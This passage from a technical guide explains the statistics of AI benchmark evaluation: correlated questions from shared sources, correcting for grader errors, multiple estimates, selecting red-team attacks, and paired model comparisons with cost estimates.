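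### Questions that share a source

Different questions can be nearly as repetitive as repeated runs of the same question. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school math problems, has many versions of each problem, made by changing the names and numbers in a template. A model that can solve one version can usually solve the others.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from this benchmark and scoring a small mathematics model on them. The draws had the same mix of difficulty levels but different numbers of templates.

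| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of 95% intervals that assume independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, so a reader could not have told from the reported results that the last row was much less reliable than the first. With only ten templates, a 10-point difference between two versions of a model could be due to chance.

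Survey statisticians plan for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. With m questions per source, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between the outcomes of two questions from the same source. The formula follows from adding up variances. Each of the m outcomes contributes its own variance, plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the m − 1 outcomes it is correlated with. If ρ is 0, the questions are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, the extra questions from a source add no information.

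To keep the same precision, the evaluator multiplies the number of independent trials by the design effect. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. On SWE-bench Verified, where AI agents fix bugs in 12 software repositories, tasks from the same repository had a ρ of only 0.037. Starting from 391 trials, with five questions per source, this gives:

| Benchmark type | ρ | Design effect | Trials | Sources |
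|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one template | 0.74 | 3.96 | about 1,548 | about 310 |
| Tasks from one repository | 0.037 | 1.148 | about 449 | about 90 |

Even the mild correlation between tasks from one repository means that SWE-bench Verified can't support a margin of 5 points for software repositories in general. It has 500 tasks, more than the 449 required, but far fewer than 90 repositories.

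These numbers are approximate even though 391 is exact. The design effect corrects the variance, but the exact calculation adds up binomial probabilities, which don't apply to grouped questions. The value of ρ is also an estimate. In 90% of Qiu's pilot samples for GSM-Symbolic, it fell between 0.66 and 0.85, which corresponds to about 1,420 to 1,720 trials. The 0.74 was calculated from scores averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Single attempts are noisier and therefore less correlated, so 1,548 is probably too high for an evaluator who runs each problem once.

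The formula can also be wrong when the evaluator draws a large share of the available sources. It predicted that the standard deviation for ten templates would be 2.77 times the one for 100 templates, but the measured ratio on held-out questions was 3.52. Sampling without replacement had made the 100-template scores vary less. When Qiu included this effect, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

Two designs still give a strict guarantee if the evaluator draws the sources independently from a large population and weights them equally. The first picks one question at random from each of 391 sources, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution exactly. The second treats the average score on each source as one graded score between 0 and 1. The Hoeffding formula then gives 738 sources, with any number of questions per source and any correlation between them. The approximate plan for GSM-Symbolic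 already takes 310 templates and 1,548 trials, so writing 81 more templates and running each of the 391 once seems better unless templates are very expensive.

An evaluator who can't get more sources needs a value of ρ, and may be able to estimate it from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten earlier submissions to predict how much concentrating the tasks in fewer repositories would raise the standard deviation. For two or more repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the median for the other 119 submissions, and using only three earlier submissions worked nearly as well. But individual submissions varied a lot. If there are no earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

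The groups should be real sources. Qiu found that the formula fitted almost as well on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, when the "sources" were just combinations of subject and difficulty. The scores varied because each sample had a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels, and keeping the mix constant fixed this without extra trials.

For analysing the results, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation adds a term to the usual squared standard error for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the usual one, so the test gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues that favoured Wilson intervals used independent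 questions, so it isn't evidence that those intervals are reliable on a test like DROP.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of sources, because they estimate the variation between sources from those in the sample. Qiu tested a similar method that resamples whole sources. Its 95% intervals had 85% coverage with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository, coverage was zero, since there was nothing to resample. In these cases, multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, taking ρ from earlier data, gave coverage of 93% to 95%.

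### When the grader makes mistakes

Adding new questions or sources is no better than adding trials at removing grading errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model's true success rate is p, its expected observed rate is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p, by the formula given earlier for red-team judges.

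A model that succeeds 50% of the time will appear to succeed 60% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed 84% of the time. The grader's errors cancel out only when the true success rate is 75%. With 391 trials, the first model's score will be within 5 points of 60% more than 95% of the time, so the reported interval will almost always exclude the true rate of 50%.

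If the grader's error rates are known, solving this equation for p gives a corrected estimate:

(observed rate − 0.3) / 0.6

Dividing by 0.6 widens a margin of 5 points to 8.3. For a corrected margin of 5 points, the observed rate must be within 3 points of its expected value, which takes 1,084 trials instead of 391.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues derive a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. For the 50% model, it implies that a margin of 5 points takes about 640 human-graded answers, half of them correct and half wrong, even with an unlimited number of automatically graded trials. With a grader this poor, people could reach the same margin by grading only 391 random answers, without the AI grader. If the grader were right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers,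 about 90 human-graded answers would be enough.

Lee and colleagues show that error rates measured once can be reused to correct results on new data if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer, reusing them can mislead, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. One way to see the problem is to compare, across models, the grader's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which was 0.6 in the example above. When one AI grader marked biology questions, this difference was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's, barely better than guessing. A comparison there that used one set of error rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately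 on each model before using the same correction for both.

The correction can't fix a test in which a weak grader finds no failures. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that handle transactions, describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without separate human checks. If the detection rate is unknown, no number of unflagged trials is enough to set a limit. If the judge were known to detect exactly 20% of failures, 1,497 unflagged trials would support a failure rate below 1%, compared with 299 for a perfect judge.

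## Dividing a budget among models, subgroups and attacks

So far, the evaluator has chosen a margin and calculated the number of trials. In practice, the number of trials is often fixed first. A benchmark has 75 or 500 questions, or the budget covers 2,000 runs, and the evaluator needs to know what margin that number gives.

At 95% confidence, the quick formulas give margins of 0.98/√n (normal) and 1.36/√n (Hoeffding). The exact margin is the smallest one whose worst-case coverage, computed with Chen's list of success rates, is at least 95%. The table lists all three margins in percentage points, rounded up. An error exactly equal to the margin counts as a hit.

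| Trials | Normal | Exact | Hoeffding | Benchmark of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 30.4 | LangChain tool use |
| 75 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 15.7 | MLE-bench |
| 100 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 13.6 | |
| 300 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 | FrontierMath (approximate size) |
| 500 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | |

The benchmark sizes come from Bowyer and colleagues (2025). MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath contains advanced problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. *BudgetBench* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) still lists SWE-bench Verified at 500 tasks.

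These margins assume one run per question. They apply to a wider population of tasks if the questions are independent draws from it. They are usually too wide if the goal is only to estimate the success rate on the fixed benchmark.

The exact margin is close to the normal one throughout. The difference matters a little at 20 trials, where the normal margin has worst-case coverage of about 93%. The Wald interval has much lower worst-case coverage, but the margins in the table avoid its main weakness by assuming the largest possible variance.

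Estimates for small categories are much less precise. FrontierMath had 23 categories in 2025, or about 13 problems each, which gives a margin of about 27 points. Some categories had fewer than three problems, and a model can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on a category with two. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat each sub-task separately and not rely on the size of the whole benchmark. That is right for claims about a sub-task, but the margin based on the whole benchmark still holds for the overall average on a fixed set of questions, because differences in difficulty never lower the interval's coverage.

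### How evaluators choose their numbers

Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, based the size of a test set on the expected error rate. For a handwriting recogniser that gets about 1% of characters wrong, they called for at least 10,000 independent characters at 95% confidence. By the normal formula, a test of that size measures a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, or a fifth of the rate.

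Guyon and colleagues suggested taking 100 characters from each of 100 writers. These count as 10,000 independent trials only if characters by the same writer are independent of each other. With a correlation of just 0.01 between them, the design effect is 1.99, and the sample is equivalent to only about 5,000 independent characters.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the values that language models and people express in everyday dilemmas. It uses the normal formula to decide how many dilemmas to give each person. Every dilemma offers four actions, each reflecting a different one of ten values, so any given value appears in 40% of the dilemmas. With a margin of 15 points at 95% confidence, the formula gives 42.7 appearances per value, and dividing by 0.4 gives 107 dilemmas.

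This choice has a stated margin, which most papers don't give. With 43 trials and a margin of 15 points, the worst-case coverage is 93.4%, slightly below 95%. The guarantee also covers only one value for one person, while the study estimates ten values for each.

Other papers look for the point where results stop changing. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each question to measure how often a model gets it right. They chose 100 to balance cost against reliability, using the normal formula only as a guideline. To check this choice, they drew smaller samples from 200 runs and found that their scores and the ranking of the methods they compared were mostly stable by 100.

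For a single question, 100 runs give a margin of error of 10 points. The stability check makes the estimate look more precise because it compares the 100 runs with a set of 200 that includes them. The 100-run estimate is typically only about 70% as far from the 200-run average as it is from the true rate. The paper also ranks several methods of predicting these success rates by their average squared error. On average, sampling noise adds the same amount to every method's error, at most 0.0025, so 100 runs seem ample for the ranking.

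In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether models keep their answers when irrelevant context precedes a question. They ran each question 30 times with the context and 30 times without, because the results appeared to settle after about 20 runs. They gave no margin of error, but 30 runs estimate the success rate on one question to within about 18 percentage points.

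A running average flattens whether or not it is accurate, because each new result counts for less. If a model succeeds half the time, the change in the average between run 20 and run 30 has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, while the error after run 30 has a standard deviation of 9 points. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that there were enough runs.

Rao and Jaggi tested ways of fitting long material into a limited prompt. They used 89 questions per task so that each question would change the score by only 1.12 points. This makes the score less coarse, but the margin of error is still more than 10 points, and their 95% intervals are mostly about 20 points wide.

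### Many estimates at once

Suppose an evaluator measures a model's success rate in 20 categories, with 391 trials in each. Each estimate has at most a 5% chance of being off by 5 percentage points or more. If that chance is exactly 5% for each estimate and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 estimates is off by that much is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The union bound gives a simple way to control this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. To be 95% confident that all 20 estimates are within their margins, the evaluator can allow each one a miss probability of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and use that as δ in any of the formulas. For a margin of 5 points:

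| Estimates | δ for each | Normal | Exact | Hoeffding | Total trials, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 385 | 391 | 738 | 391 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 915 | 921 | 1,337 | 18,420 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 1,645 | 1,651 | 2,120 | 1,651,000 |

The last row could be a red-team test of 5 models with 10 attacks in each of 20 categories. Going from one estimate to 1,000 multiplies the trials per estimate by only about four, because the required number of trials grows slowly as δ shrinks. The total is large mainly because there are 1,000 combinations to test, which would take 391,000 trials even without the joint guarantee.

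With 2,000 trials, an evaluator can estimate one success rate to within about 2.2 points. Splitting the trials equally among 20 categories leaves 100 for each, which gives a margin of 10 points for each category taken alone, or about 15 points if all 20 margins must hold at once. The overall average across the categories keeps its margin of 2.2 points, so the evaluator can still report it alongside the less precise category results.

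The same calculation applies to the questionnaire by Huang and colleagues. For joint 95% confidence in all ten of a person's values, each value needs a δ of 0.005, which raises the number of questions given by the normal formula from 107 to 219.

If the estimates come from independent trials, the Šidák correction needs slightly fewer of them. Each of 20 estimates then needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, which lowers the sample size per estimate under the normal approximation from 915 to 910. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, consider both the Šidák correction and the union bound. They simulate systems that can follow many different control strategies and measure several properties of each strategy from the same runs. They use the union bound throughout, because measurements from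 the same runs are not independent and because it makes it easier to divide δ unequally among the estimates.

Their method for an open-ended search would also suit a red team that keeps inventing attacks. The first batch of attacks gets a fixed fraction of δ, the second gets the same fraction of what remains, and so on. If δ is 5% and the fraction is one half, successive batches get 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625%, ..., which never add up to more than 5%. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how many batches there will be, though later ones need more trials per estimate.

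A claim that every category meets a threshold needs no correction for the number of categories. Suppose a developer will claim that the failure rate is below 1% in all 20 categories only if each one passes 299 trials without a failure. If the claim is false, at least one category has a failure rate of 1% or more, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the developer makes a false claim with probability at most 5%. A correction is needed if the developer will instead list whichever categories pass and claim a rate below 1% for each, because every category is then another chance to make a false claim. By the union bound, requiring 597 trials without a failure in each listed category keeps the probability of any false claim at or below 5%.

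### Reporting the strongest attack

Red teams often try several attacks and report the success rate of the best one. If they estimate that rate from the same trials they used to pick the attack, the estimate will be too high on average, because they are more likely to pick an attack if chance raised its observed success rate.

For example, if 20 attacks each succeed 10% of the time and each is tried 100 times, the highest observed rate will be about 16% on average. In about a third of such tests, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the attack with the highest rate will lie entirely above 10%, compared with at most 2.5% of tests for an attack chosen beforehand. The same bias affects the highest observed rate among several prompts, training checkpoints or models.

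D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number of coin-tossing experiments. If someone keeps only the experiment with the most heads and computes an ordinary interval from it, a fair coin will often look biased. They propose either collecting new data for the winner or using an interval that allows for all the candidates.

When only the winning attack's success rate matters, estimating it from new data takes far fewer trials than estimating every attack's rate. Screening 20 attacks with 100 trials each takes 2,000 trials, and another 391 trials of the winner are enough to estimate its success rate to within 5 points, for a total of 2,391. Estimating all 20 rates jointly to within 5 points takes 18,420. For a claim about one fixed benchmark, the new trials can rerun the same questions. A claim about a wider population of tasks needs new questions, since an attack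 may have won because it happened to suit the old ones.

Fresh trials can't show that the selected attack is the strongest, but the joint guarantee limits how much weaker it can be. If all 20 observed rates are within 5 points of the true ones, the attack with the highest observed rate is at most 10 points weaker than the true best, because its observed rate may be 5 points too high and the best attack's 5 points too low.

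Neither approach covers attacks that nobody tried. D'Argenio and colleagues face the same limitation when they search for good control strategies, because a finite search lets them guarantee that some level of performance is achievable, but not that nothing better exists. Their software divides its simulation runs about equally between searching for promising strategies and evaluating those strategies with new runs. An equal split also seems a reasonable starting point for a red team, which would learn little about the risk from a precise estimate for a weak attack.

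### Comparing two models

When two models' scores each have a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them can be off by as much as 10 points, if one score is too high and the other too low. On SWE-bench Verified, with a margin of 4.4 points per model, the difference can be off by 8.8 points. The confidence is also lower, because if each margin holds with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 90% confidence that both hold.

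Estimating the difference between two models directly takes fewer questions than estimating each model's rate separately. If the models answer separate random sets of questions, the variances of their scores add up, and the normal formula for the difference becomes n = z²/(2ε²). For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, that is 769 questions per model. Getting the same margin by estimating each rate to within 2.5 points would take 1,537 per model.

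Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number further. A question that both models pass, or both fail, contributes nothing to the difference. Let b be the share of questions that only model A passes and c the share that only model B passes. The variance of the difference per question is b + c − (b − c)², so a slightly cautious version of the normal formula is

n = z² · (b + c)/ε²

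| Questions on which exactly one model passes | Shared questions for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 769 |
| 20% | 308 |
| 10% | 154 |

The first row matches two unrelated models that each succeed half the time, so pairing gains nothing. Bowyer and colleagues point out that pairing can even increase the variance if one model tends to pass the questions that the other fails. More often, the same questions are hard for both. The evaluator has to estimate the rate of disagreement beforehand, perhaps from earlier models. The Hoeffding formula works without this estimate but requires 2,952 shared questions, because the difference on each question can range from −1 to 1.

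The results from Rao and Jaggi show how much the precision depends on disagreement. They tested a Qwen3 model on 50 questions about long texts, with two runs each. They compared several ways of shortening the text with giving the model the full text, up to about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

| Method compared with the full text | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the most recent 8,000 tokens | −20 points | −34 to −7 |
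| Retrieving relevant passages, up to 8,000 tokens | −7 points | −17 to +2 |
| Retrieving relevant passages, up to 32,000 tokens | −1 point | −4 to +2 |

All three comparisons used the same 50 questions, but the last interval is less than a quarter as wide as the first because retrieval at the larger size rarely changed whether the model answered correctly. The separate intervals for the full text and for retrieval at 8,000 tokens each extend about 14 points on either side, so comparing only those two scores would have been much less informative.

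Fifty questions were enough to detect a loss of 20 points but not one of 7. If the observed loss stayed at 7 points, the interval would exclude zero with a little over 90 questions. But the observed loss varies from test to test, so with that many questions, a true loss of 7 points would produce an interval that excludes zero only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 190 questions.

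An exact test can also check whether two models differ, using only the questions on which they disagree. If neither model is better, each is equally likely to win such a question, so the number of wins follows a binomial distribution with p = 1/2. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 500 questions and A wins 60 of them, for a lead of 4 points. The paired normal interval is 4 points plus or minus 3.9, which just excludes zero. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. For small tests, where the normal approximation is worse, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

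### What surplus trials cost

The excess trials of the Hoeffding formula matter more when each trial is expensive. A single call to a model can cost very little. The Qwen3 tests by Rao and Jaggi took 700 calls and cost $0.91, or about $0.0013 per call. In another of their experiments, 5,122 answers cost $5.01, including grading by a second model.

An AI agent that works on a task for a long time costs far more. The last column below assumes $5 per run as an illustration, but costs vary widely with the model and the task. The surplus is the Hoeffding sample size minus the exact one, for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence.

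| Evaluation | Exact number | Surplus trials | Cost of surplus at $0.0013 | Cost of surplus at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate | 391 | 347 | $0.45 | $1,735 |
| 20 categories jointly | 18,420 | 8,320 | $11 | $41,600 |
| 1,000 combinations jointly | 1,651,000 | 469,000 | $610 | $2.3 million |

An evaluator loses almost nothing by using the simpler formula when each trial costs a fraction of a cent, but at $5 per trial the exact calculation saves more than it costs, even for a single success rate. Time can matter as much as money. The 347 surplus runs add about 170 hours of machine time if each agent run takes half an hour, and 58 hours of work if an expert spends ten minutes reviewing each transcript.

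The questions may be the largest cost. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At roughly $3,900 per contract, 347 unnecessary contracts would cost about $1.4 million.

For a large grid, testing fewer combinations saves more money than changing the formula. At $5 per run, testing 500 combinations instead of all 1,000 would save more than $4 million with the exact calculation and the same joint guarantee.
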